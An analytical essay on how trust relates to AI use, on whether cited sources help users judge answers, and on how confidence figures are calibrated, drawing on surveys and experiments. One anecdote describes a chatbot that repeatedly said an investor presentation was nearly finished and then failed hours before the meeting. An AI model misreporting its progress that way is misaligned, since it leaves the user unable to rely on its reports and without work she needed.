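Breadth of use is how many people use AI and how often. Depth is how much important work they hand over to it and how much of that work they leave unchecked. Trying a tool takes almost no trust, because a bad answer wastes only a minute. People use a tool often only if it is worth the trouble, but someone who checks every answer can use AI all day without trusting it much. Handing over important work takes a lot of trust if the work is hard to check.

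In the delegation model, a user who checks the AI's output catches every error, so the threshold for using it stays at one third however much damage an error would do. For a user who can't check, the threshold rises with the damage from an unnoticed error, from 57% when the damage is 4 to 88% when it is 40 and 98.5% when it is 400.

Someone who thinks AI is right 60% of the time should use it for anything they can check easily, and for trivial tasks they can't check, but not for important ones they can't check. In a survey, this person would be counted as a regular user with little trust in AI, and those two answers would be consistent.

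### Use and trust in 47 countries

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne researchers conducted the study independently, with some funding from the accounting firm KPMG. Three of their findings seem to show that people use AI they distrust, but each finding is based on a different group of respondents.

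| Finding | Who answered | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| 66% use AI regularly | Everyone | Deliberate use at least every few months, for personal life, work or study |
| 46% are willing to trust AI | Everyone, but each person was asked about only one of four kinds of AI | Being at least "somewhat willing" |
| 66% have relied on AI's output without evaluating it | Employees who use AI at work | Having ever done so, even rarely |

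The word "regularly" in the first finding somewhat overstates how often people used AI. Only 38% used it at least weekly, and another 28% used it every month or every few months.

The researchers asked each person how much they trusted one randomly chosen category: generative AI (which includes chatbots), AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Trust ranged from 42% for hiring and promotion to 52% for healthcare, with generative AI at 44%. A daily ChatGPT user who reported distrust may therefore have been answering about software that screens job applicants.

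If 66% of people use AI and 46% are willing to trust it, at least 20% must use it without being willing to trust it. Some of those users may be neutral, since 19% of people were neither willing nor unwilling to trust AI and only 35% were unwilling. At least 1% of people must therefore both use AI and be unwilling to trust it (66 + 35 − 100), and the minimum for generative AI is 3%. The true overlap is probably much larger, but the headline figures aren't enough to calculate it.

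The finding about unchecked output is also weaker than it sounds. It includes 24% who had relied on such output only rarely, which leaves 42% who did so at least sometimes. That 42% may not distrust AI, because 53% of employees in the same survey were willing to trust it at work, and they could in principle include everyone in the 42%.

People generally use AI more in countries where they trust it more. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Finland and Hungary were exceptions. Finland had the lowest trust of any country, at 25%, yet 55% of Finns used AI. In Hungary, more than half were willing to trust AI, but only 50% used it.

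Changes over time offer a better test. The team had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the second survey, the share of employees who ever used AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI had fallen from 52% to 43%. But the comparison of trust leaves out generative AI, which the first survey didn't cover, so people may have grown warier of AI in hospitals while taking up chatbots.

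Both surveys also asked employees how much they trusted AI for work. In the United States, the share using AI at work rose from 37% to 66%, while average trust rose only from 4.1 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. In Britain, use rose from 37% to 60%, while average trust fell from 4.1 to 4.0. The two surveys questioned different people, but a large rise in trust would probably have shown up in samples this size. The most likely explanation is that useful tools became widely available and people began using them without coming to trust AI more.

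### Trust, acceptance and use

Gillespie and colleagues nonetheless argue that trust is central to adoption. They found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and frequency of use, so differences in trust account for about 23% of the variation in use. Use was slightly less correlated with the benefits people expected or experienced, at 0.40 to 0.41. The correlations don't show whether trust or use came first.

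The team also built a statistical model that predicts trust and acceptance, meaning how far people approve of AI's use. It doesn't predict whether they use AI themselves, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that trust drives use.

The model has four drivers, each of which can affect acceptance directly or by changing trust. The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. For example, when people's confidence in safeguards and institutions is one standard deviation higher, their trust is 0.62 standard deviations higher, other things equal. A rise of one standard deviation in trust goes with a rise of 0.43 standard deviations in acceptance, so multiplying a driver's coefficient for trust by 0.43 gives its indirect link with acceptance.

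| Driver | Link with trust | Link with acceptance, through trust | Direct link with acceptance | Total link with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in safeguards and institutions | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust, but this may be partly because the questions about trust overlap with those about its drivers. The institutional driver, for example, includes confidence that companies and governments will develop AI in the public interest, which is itself a kind of trust. Acceptance is also a poor measure of use, since someone may use a chatbot every day but wish it had never been invented, or approve of hospitals using AI without ever using a chatbot themselves.

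The survey's most direct evidence on what limits use is the reasons given by the 27% of employees who never used AI at work. Of these, 58% said it wasn't helpful or necessary for their job, 19% preferred to work without it, and only 12% said they didn't trust it. In several wealthy countries, including the United States, 15% to 20% cited distrust. This survey included distrust among the possible answers, but the published accounts of Gallup's survey don't list it as one.

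Distrust looked more important in Pew's survey of Americans, but Pew asked people to rate each reason separately, which probably leads them to give more reasons than choosing from a list would. Lack of need or interest was the top reason in both surveys.

### Developers who doubt AI's accuracy

Software developers show more clearly that people can use AI while distrusting it. Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed over 49,000 developers and found that 84% used AI tools in their work or planned to, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output. Only 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

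The 84% includes 5.3% who only planned to use AI. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 47.1% used it daily, 17.7% weekly and 13.7% monthly, for a total of 78.5%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24.5% of developers used AI while distrusting its accuracy. This is better evidence than the global survey, because both questions were about tools developers use in their own work.

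Developers' use of AI also grew as their trust in it fell. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. LeadDev's *Trust in AI coding tools is plummeting* (2025) reports that trust in AI's accuracy fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. Stack Overflow has published inconsistent figures for trust in 2025. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) puts it at 29%, down from 40%, while the company's 2026 results put it at 31%. All three figures for 2025 are far below the 79% of developers who used AI that year.

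Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that adoption has outpaced confidence and that the gap "is shaping how quickly AI can scale". His company sells data that it markets as a way to make AI more trustworthy, so it benefits if customers agree. Its own surveys make it unlikely that distrust has kept many developers from using AI at all, though distrust could still affect what they use it for.

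In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 14,304 people answered a more direct question about how far they trusted AI's output at work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it only for low-risk tasks | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
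| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's reported rise in trust, from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, is based on two different questions. The 2025 survey asked how much developers trusted AI's accuracy, on a scale from high distrust to high trust. The 2026 survey asked when they trusted it, and the 87% combines the four answers that express some trust. A developer who expects mistakes and checks every line could have answered "distrust" in 2025 and chosen the most popular answer in 2026 without changing their mind.

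Counting only the two answers about "many tasks", which add up to 22.9%, would be an equally unsound way to show that trust had fallen. The mix of people answering may also have differed between the two years. In 2025, 16.2% of developers neither used AI nor planned to, but in 2026 only 0.5% said they were unsure or didn't use it, so many non-users may have skipped the question.

The new question can't show a trend, but it gives more detail about how much developers trust AI. The most common answer was that they use AI and check its work, which is the best choice over a wide range of beliefs in the delegation model. Only one developer in fifteen trusted AI for important decisions.

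Developers' use of AI fits these answers. Among those who use AI coding tools, 73% use them every day, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). When they develop with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they already know, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair the live software that customers depend on. Low trust may be one reason for the difference. Employers may also forbid using AI on live software, AI may be worse at this work, or many developers may not do this work at all.

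### People who keep using AI after it fails

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why people use tools they don't trust. The researchers studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The main participants recorded videos about three of their experiences with AI, and the researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work.

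Participants most often reported a greater sense of agency, meaning they felt more able to shape their own lives. Some finished tasks faster, while others understood their feelings better or dealt more confidently with doctors. Even serious errors did little to reduce use among people who felt such gains.

One business owner asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It kept replying that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She continued to use the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult. A medical student who had asked AI for investment advice found that it had invented a key figure. He laughed it off, saying that it couldn't break his trust because he had never trusted it.

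Beacock and colleagues conclude that people weigh the benefits of AI against the damage its errors could do, rather than deciding whether to trust it. They argue that the usual theories, in which good performance builds trust in machines and errors destroy it, may no longer explain how people use AI.

In the delegation model, a large enough benefit can outweigh frequent errors, which supports the first half of this argument. But people need some idea of how likely errors are to weigh them, and that expectation is a form of trust. A salesman in the study said he would take the risk if an error was unlikely and would do little damage. The business owner also seems to have trusted the chatbot more than she should have, or she would have started on the presentation earlier. She kept using it, but that doesn't show she would give it another urgent job.

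The choice of participants limits what the study can show about adoption. The researchers recruited daily users and a few of their friends and relatives, with no comparison group of non-users. Someone who had given up on AI after a bad error would not have qualified as a main participant. Google paid for the study and its employees led it, and the company has an interest in the finding that errors don't drive users away. The researchers warn that the sample isn't representative and that some of the gains may be illusory.

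### Does trust matter mainly for important work?

The developers' answers suggest that trust has more to do with how much people rely on AI than with whether they use it. Anthropic's data on coding agents also suggest this, since experienced users approved everything automatically in a larger share of sessions than newcomers did. But frequent users don't necessarily develop a general trust that lets them stop checking. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 15 researchers described their thinking as they worked with AI, and 11 had to keep re-establishing their trust by verifying its output.

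The global survey found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and how often people use AI, which is evidence against separating frequency of use too sharply from depth of use. Depth might explain part of the correlation, since someone who trusts AI with important work has more reasons to open it. But trust could also affect frequency directly, because people who expect mostly wrong answers won't ask many questions, even if the answers are easy to check.

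How deeply people use AI also depends on more than trust. In the study by Beacock and colleagues, people with unpredictable lives and little support tended to consult AI about more sensitive matters. One woman, who was working several jobs and had recently lost a parent, asked it about her health, her grief and an abusive manager. A teacher with a stable life and close friends used it mainly for administration and lesson planning.

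The difference may come from people's alternatives. In the delegation model, someone who can't check the AI's answers needs it to be right 88% of the time if managing alone is worth 4, but only 80% if managing alone is worth nothing. A person with nobody else to ask may therefore hand over more important matters without trusting AI more than others do.

Pressure at work could have a similar effect. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees under more strain were somewhat more likely to use AI carelessly (a correlation of 0.31). Almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use it. Someone with an hour to finish a report may submit an AI draft unchecked even though they expect it to contain mistakes.

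### Changing trust at random

To find out whether trust causes use, researchers would need to change trust in a randomly chosen group of people and record what they do afterwards. Cheng and colleagues did part of this in their flattery experiments, but the flattery also changed the product, and they measured people's intentions rather than their later use. The section on track records describes a field experiment on errors and later use.

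The measure of trust has to match the kind of use. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants answered questions about trust and also played a game for money. Each received 100 points and chose how many to send to an AI. The number sent was tripled, and the AI decided how much to give back. Sending more points shows trust through action, but only trust that the AI will share the proceeds. Someone could expect a chatbot to keep all the points and still rely on it to fix a spreadsheet.

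In a fuller experiment, researchers could give the same AI assistant to employees at several companies and randomly divide the employees into four groups. Everyone would read descriptions of tasks the assistant can attempt.

- The first group would also see how often the assistant succeeds at each task.
- The second would get a tool that makes its answers quicker to check.
- The third would get a version built into the software they already use.
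- The fourth would get nothing more.

The researchers would ask everyone how often they expected the assistant to be right, before and after these changes. Over the next three months, they would record whether people tried the assistant, how often they used it, which important tasks they gave it, and whether they checked the results. Experts would grade samples of the work, because people might use the assistant more without benefiting from it. With 1,100 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share who handed over important work.

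Suppose that seeing the success rates raised people's average estimate of the assistant's accuracy by 20 percentage points. If weekly use rose by 2 points and the share of people giving it important work rose by 10, each extra point of trust would have added 0.1 points to weekly use and 0.5 points to that share. Trust would then mainly affect whether people give the assistant important work. If the second or third group increased its worthwhile use more than the first at a similar cost, checking or workflow would limit use more than trust does.

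The calculation assumes that the success rates change behaviour only by changing trust. The rates might also give people ideas for using the assistant, so every group would read the same descriptions of tasks. Accurate success rates would also lower the expectations of people who had been too confident. If there were as many of them as sceptics, average trust and use might hardly change, even though both had changed their behaviour in response. The researchers would therefore need to analyse overconfident people and sceptics separately, using their initial estimates to tell them apart.

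## Do cited sources help users judge an answer?

Users can learn from an assistant's success rate how often it is right on a kind of task, but not which of its answers are wrong. Cited sources could help them judge individual answers, because they can open a source and check whether it supports what the assistant wrote. But if users take the presence of a link as a sign of quality, citations will raise their trust in wrong answers as well as right ones.

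### How a system attaches sources

An AI system can retrieve documents before it writes, look for support afterwards, or quote passages that software can match to the original. Researchers call the first approach retrieval-augmented generation. It usually has four steps:

1. The software turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns documents, and the software picks out the most relevant passages.
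3. The software gives the language model those passages along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and marks which source supports each statement.

Each step can go wrong. A badly worded query finds the wrong documents. The search may return pages that are outdated or dishonest. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports one such case. The software may cut off a passage just before an important qualification. Finally, the model may misread the passages, add something it learned in training, or attach the wrong source to a statement.

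*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, describes an answer from Google's Gemini that had several of these faults. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk made a Nazi salute, and told it to use Radio France's material where possible. Gemini presented a satirical segment as fact and misquoted it. Its link led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information.

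When retrieval works, it can improve an answer even if nobody opens the links. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had people compare answers from a Gemini model with and without web search, and hid the citations. Neither version won significantly more of the 544 comparisons overall, but people preferred the one with search for factual questions.

A system can also generate an answer without sources and then search for pages to cite. For an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) used an answer from ChatGPT as a Google query and attached either the top result or the top five. Such links don't show where the answer came from, and the pages may cover the same subject without supporting the answer. The search also favours pages that agree with the answer, so if the answer repeats a common myth, the search will tend to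 find pages that repeat it too.

A more careful system would compare each statement with its cited page and remove any that the page doesn't support. Miroyan and colleagues built such a check for their research. A language model split answers into claims, compared each with the cited page, and labelled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The researchers ran the check on only about 800 conversations because it was expensive and some pages were hard to download. The checking model can also make mistakes.

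Quotations are simpler to check. The model copies a passage word for word, and ordinary software searches the document for that passage. If there is no match, the software rejects the quotation. This check would have caught Gemini's altered quotation, provided the software had the segment's transcript, but it would not have revealed that the segment was satire. An exact quotation can also mislead out of context or fail to support the statement beside it.

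### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced two measures of how well an AI search tool cites its sources. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Recall covers every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one, but not questions to the user or statements about the system itself. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts toward precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does. For example, if an answer states that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit, both citations count.

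Here is an example with ten statements and 12 citations:

| Statements | Citations | Citations that count as supporting | Statements with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with one good citation each | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One with a good citation and an irrelevant one | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One that needs both of its citations | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One with two irrelevant citations | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One with no citation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
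| *Total: ten* | *12* | *9* | *8* |

Recall is 8/10, or 0.8, and precision is 9/12, or 0.75. Liu and colleagues also combine the two in a harmonic mean, here 2 × 0.8 × 0.75 / (0.8 + 0.75), or about 0.77. An evaluation needs both measures because a system could get high recall by citing every page on the internet for every statement, but its precision would be very low.

A reader can see that the last statement has no citation. The statement with two irrelevant citations looks better supported than most of the others, and only someone who opens the links will find out that it isn't. For readers who don't click, wrong citations are therefore more misleading than missing ones.

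Neither measure shows whether a statement is true. An answer that accurately cites a propaganda site for everything it contains scores 1 on both.

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues tested four AI search engines that are now long out of date. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suggest that some systems copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but filled their answers with irrelevant text.

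### Source errors in AI assistants

In the more recent EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers. They recorded a sourcing problem if the cited page didn't support a claim, if the assistant described its sources wrongly or in a way nobody could verify, or if it gave no sources.

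| Assistant | Answers with a significant sourcing problem | Answers with a significant problem of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| *All four* | *31%* | *45%* |

Gemini accounted for more than half of the sourcing problems. The other three assistants had sourcing problems in about 18% of their responses. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC also lists subtler errors, such as crediting the wrong outlet for syndicated content.

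These figures count whole answers, so they are not comparable with recall and precision. If each statement has a 95% chance of being supported by its citations, independently of the others, about 40% of ten-statement answers will contain at least one unsupported statement. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, since they want AI companies to give them clearer credit and more control over how assistants use their journalism.

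The assistants did seem to be improving. In the BBC's part of the new study, 37% of answers had at least one significant problem, down from 51% in a similar test the BBC had run earlier. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures for all broadcasters. The assistants now run on newer models, so their current error rates may be quite different.

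### Do citations make people trust an answer more?

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured how citations affect stated trust. In spring 2024 they showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The answers were worded the same for everyone, but only some participants saw links to sources. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

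Links raised the trust score by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. Both effects are small, but the second nearly offsets the effect of the AI label, since people were only 0.14 points more willing to share the same text when it appeared as an ordinary search result instead of an AI answer.

The researchers also replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant, and they conclude that even wrong citations raise trust. However, the other links in those answers were valid, so the experiment doesn't show that entirely false citations would raise trust as much. Only two questions had an irrelevant replacement link, and the estimate for those is too imprecise to rule out a fall in trust large enough to cancel the benefit of having links.

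When the researchers asked Google's AI about government policy to fight inflation, its answer mistakenly included raising spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article on "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", but links still raised people's trust in the answer.

Another group saw no links, but some statements were highlighted in colour. Green meant that Google Search had found similar content, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Trust was 0.34 points lower when an answer had only orange highlighting than when it had both colours. Li and Aral report that both versions reduced trust. But if participants saw each version about equally often, nearly all of the fall would have come from the orange-only version.

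That fall may have been justified, because orange marked claims that other web pages contradicted. But people rated whole answers, so the experiment can't show whether they distrusted those claims in particular.

Ding and colleagues also measured stated trust, but they included a group who saw only irrelevant citations. Their 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw relevant ones, and some saw links chosen at random from those for other people's questions. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. One citation raised trust about as much as five.

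Random citations no longer raised trust when people checked them. Average trust in those answers was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. People who checked may have been more doubtful to begin with, but the result suggests that an irrelevant link reassures people mainly when they don't check it.

The Search Arena data show which answers people prefer, not how much they trust them. Users of the site asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems, and voted for the better one. Miroyan and colleagues collected over 12,000 votes in spring 2025 and estimated how each feature of an answer was related to its chance of winning. On their scale, a one-unit lead in supporting citations was associated with a rise in that chance from 50% to 57.1%, and the same lead in irrelevant citations with a rise to 56.8%. The number of contradicting citations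 made no significant difference.

Irrelevant citations did almost as well as supporting ones, but these are correlations, and answers with many citations of either kind may also be more thorough. The irrelevant citations were less obviously wrong than Ding and colleagues' random links. Some led to pages on a related subject, and others accompanied claims that went slightly beyond the page's content.

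### Do citations help people accept the right answers?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how people used right and wrong answers from an AI. They gave 308 people hard questions with two possible answers, along with a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses included an explanation, some three links, and some both.

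| What came with Theta's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations raised agreement with both. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so sources improved people's judgement rather than just making them more trusting.

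Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. The benefit of sources was smaller in this comparison. Adding them lowered agreement with wrong answers by 5.9 percentage points, but people still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers.

Whether to show an explanation alongside the sources depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way whatever its accuracy, showing sources alone would lead to more correct answers than showing both only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, showing both would be better.

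All the sources in the experiment were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. The experiment therefore shows that good sources can help people judge an answer, but it doesn't show whether false or irrelevant ones would mislead them.

### How often people open the sources

Most people in these experiments ignored most of the links. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one, and people opened a source for only 26% of the answers that cited any. Participants in the study by Ding and colleagues checked the citations for 9.8% of answers, and checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation to see the web address. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

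Li and Aral's participants spent about six seconds longer on answers with links, which is rarely enough to read a source. They spent no more time on answers with a bad link than on those with only good links, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had noticed the bad ones.

Opening a cited source seems to help. Kim and colleagues' participants got 60.1% of questions right when they opened a source, compared with 49.2% when sources were available but they didn't open any. They also took about a minute longer when they opened one. Some of the difference in accuracy may arise because careful people are more likely both to open sources and to answer correctly.

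People who don't click on citations may still use them to judge an answer. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a survey that linked trust in AI answers to the news brands they cited. A respected name helps only if the assistant has represented the source correctly. Gemini's answer about Musk named Radio France, but the link went to The Telegraph and the material was a joke.

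Users can also take a lack of sources as a reason to doubt an answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 29 people wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it cited no sources.

### When citations make checking easier

A citation makes checking faster if it leads users to the evidence sooner than their own search would. In the delegation model, this makes AI worth using at lower accuracy. But the page has to exist, and users have to be able to open it and find the relevant passage. A link to a 200-page report with no page number may save little time. Miroyan and colleagues found that people tended not to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia, and suggest that one reason is the length and breadth of its articles.

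Some citations lead only to other citations. For one claim about Musk, Gemini named a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in Le Monde. Anyone who tried to check the claim would have spent several minutes without reaching the evidence.

Users can benefit from citations by checking only a few of them. In the worked example, three of the 12 citations are bad. A user who opens one at random has a 25% chance of picking a bad one, and opening three gives a 62% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would be a good reason to check the rest. But if only one of the 12 were bad, opening three would find it only 25% of the time. Spot checks are therefore better at exposing an answer with many bad citations than at finding a single bad one.

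If users can't or won't check the sources, citations make an answer look reassuring without helping them judge it. Someone with no medical training may be unable to tell whether a clinical study supports the advice in an answer. Several links can also give the false impression that independent sources agree if all the pages copied the same report.

Showing the evidence on the same screen as the answer might help people who don't click on sources. Kim and colleagues found that people often noticed problems they could see directly. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations and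 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. This gap is larger than the effect of adding sources to an explanation, but the comparison is rough because the questions also differed.

An assistant could apply the same idea to sources by showing the supporting passage beside each claim. Selecting a claim would open a panel that shows the relevant sentences, highlights the words that support the claim, and links to the same place in the full document. If opening a link and finding the right passage took a minute, and reading the passage in a panel took ten seconds, checking all 12 citations in the worked example would take two minutes instead of 12.

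The panel would need to include the sentences around the passage. For example, users could misunderstand "The drug halved the number of deaths" if they couldn't see from the next sentence that the drug was tested on mice. Software could confirm that the quotation was exact, and a second language model could label whether it supported the claim. But users might then trust the label without reading the passage.

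None of the four studies compared links with passages shown beside the claim, so it is unclear how many people would read the passages. Even careful reading would not protect users from a bad source, because a false claim taken from a page will match the passage from that page.

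## Does showing uncertainty help users judge an answer?

Reading a cited source takes time, and most people don't do it, but a confidence figure takes only a moment to read. If an assistant put 98% beside one answer and 60% beside another, users could check only the second answer. This works only if the figures are accurate and people respond to them sensibly.

### Where confidence figures come from

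As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and software can use these probabilities to measure the model's confidence in an answer. On a multiple-choice question, the measure can be the probability of the most likely letter. For a short written answer, software can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true".

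Token probabilities take little computation to obtain, and on short questions they help identify which answers are wrong. They work less well for long answers, because a token's probability reflects the wording as well as the facts. In describing an accident, for example, a model may split its probability between "car" and "vehicle" even when the facts are not in doubt. Some companies also don't let outsiders see the probabilities.

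Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong.

Answers with different wording can mean the same thing, so a method called semantic entropy first groups answers by meaning. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose we ask a model ten times when a bridge opened. If six answers mean 1932, three mean 1931 and one means 1930, the entropy is 1.3 bits. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 3.3 if all ten differed in meaning.

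Generating ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one, and a model that keeps making the same mistake will still look confident. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, but there is only one D. An even split between those answers would give an entropy of 1 bit, lower than for the bridge question, even though every answer was wrong.

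The simplest way to show uncertainty is to ask the model to rate its confidence, which works with any chatbot. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a typical instruction, asking for a whole number from 0 to 100. As its title indicates, these numbers reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

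Whether a model states its confidence can also depend on the form of the question. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), researchers asked six models how confident they were that code they had written dealt with a particular statistical problem. In 331 cases, a model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a level of confidence when given categories.

Developers can also train a separate program to predict whether an answer is right. From answers that people have graded, the program learns which features of the question, the answer or the model's internal activity go with mistakes. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that the internal activity does contain signs of mistakes. Because the program learns from the model's actual successes and failures, it can correct for consistent overconfidence. But it needs many graded answers, and what it learns from trivia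 questions may not hold for tax law.

### Calibrated figures and useful figures

Confidence figures are calibrated if answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To measure how far a system falls short, researchers sort its answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of answers in each group:

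ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

That average doesn't show how much harm the first group could do. In the delegation model, someone who can't check an answer should rely on AI only if it is right more than 88% of the time. They would therefore accept the answers marked 90%. Those answers are right only 70% of the time, so relying on them would yield an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, compared with 4 from working alone.

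The Brier score compares each stated probability with the outcome by averaging (f − o)², where f is the probability and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In the example, the total is 70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81 + 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36 = 49, and dividing by 200 answers gives 0.245. A system that gave every answer 50% would score 0.25, only slightly worse. Marking the first group 70% instead of 90% would have lowered the example's score to 0.225.

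Good calibration alone doesn't make confidence figures useful. A system that gives every answer 80% confidence, and is right 80% of the time, has an ECE of zero but doesn't show users which answers to check. The table compares it with a system that gives 99% for half its answers and 61% for the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks.

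| Measure | Always says 80% | Says 99% or 61% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| User's payoff in the delegation model | 6.8 | 7.58 |

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

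*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that measures such as the ECE, designed for programs that sort things into categories, miss important failures in agents. An agent repeatedly decides whether to act, look for more evidence or ask for help, so a single figure at the end of an hour's work would come too late to prevent a bad step.

### What users infer from the wording

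Most chatbots don't show a confidence figure, so users have to judge an answer from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. Participants saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities, which participants didn't see.

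| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
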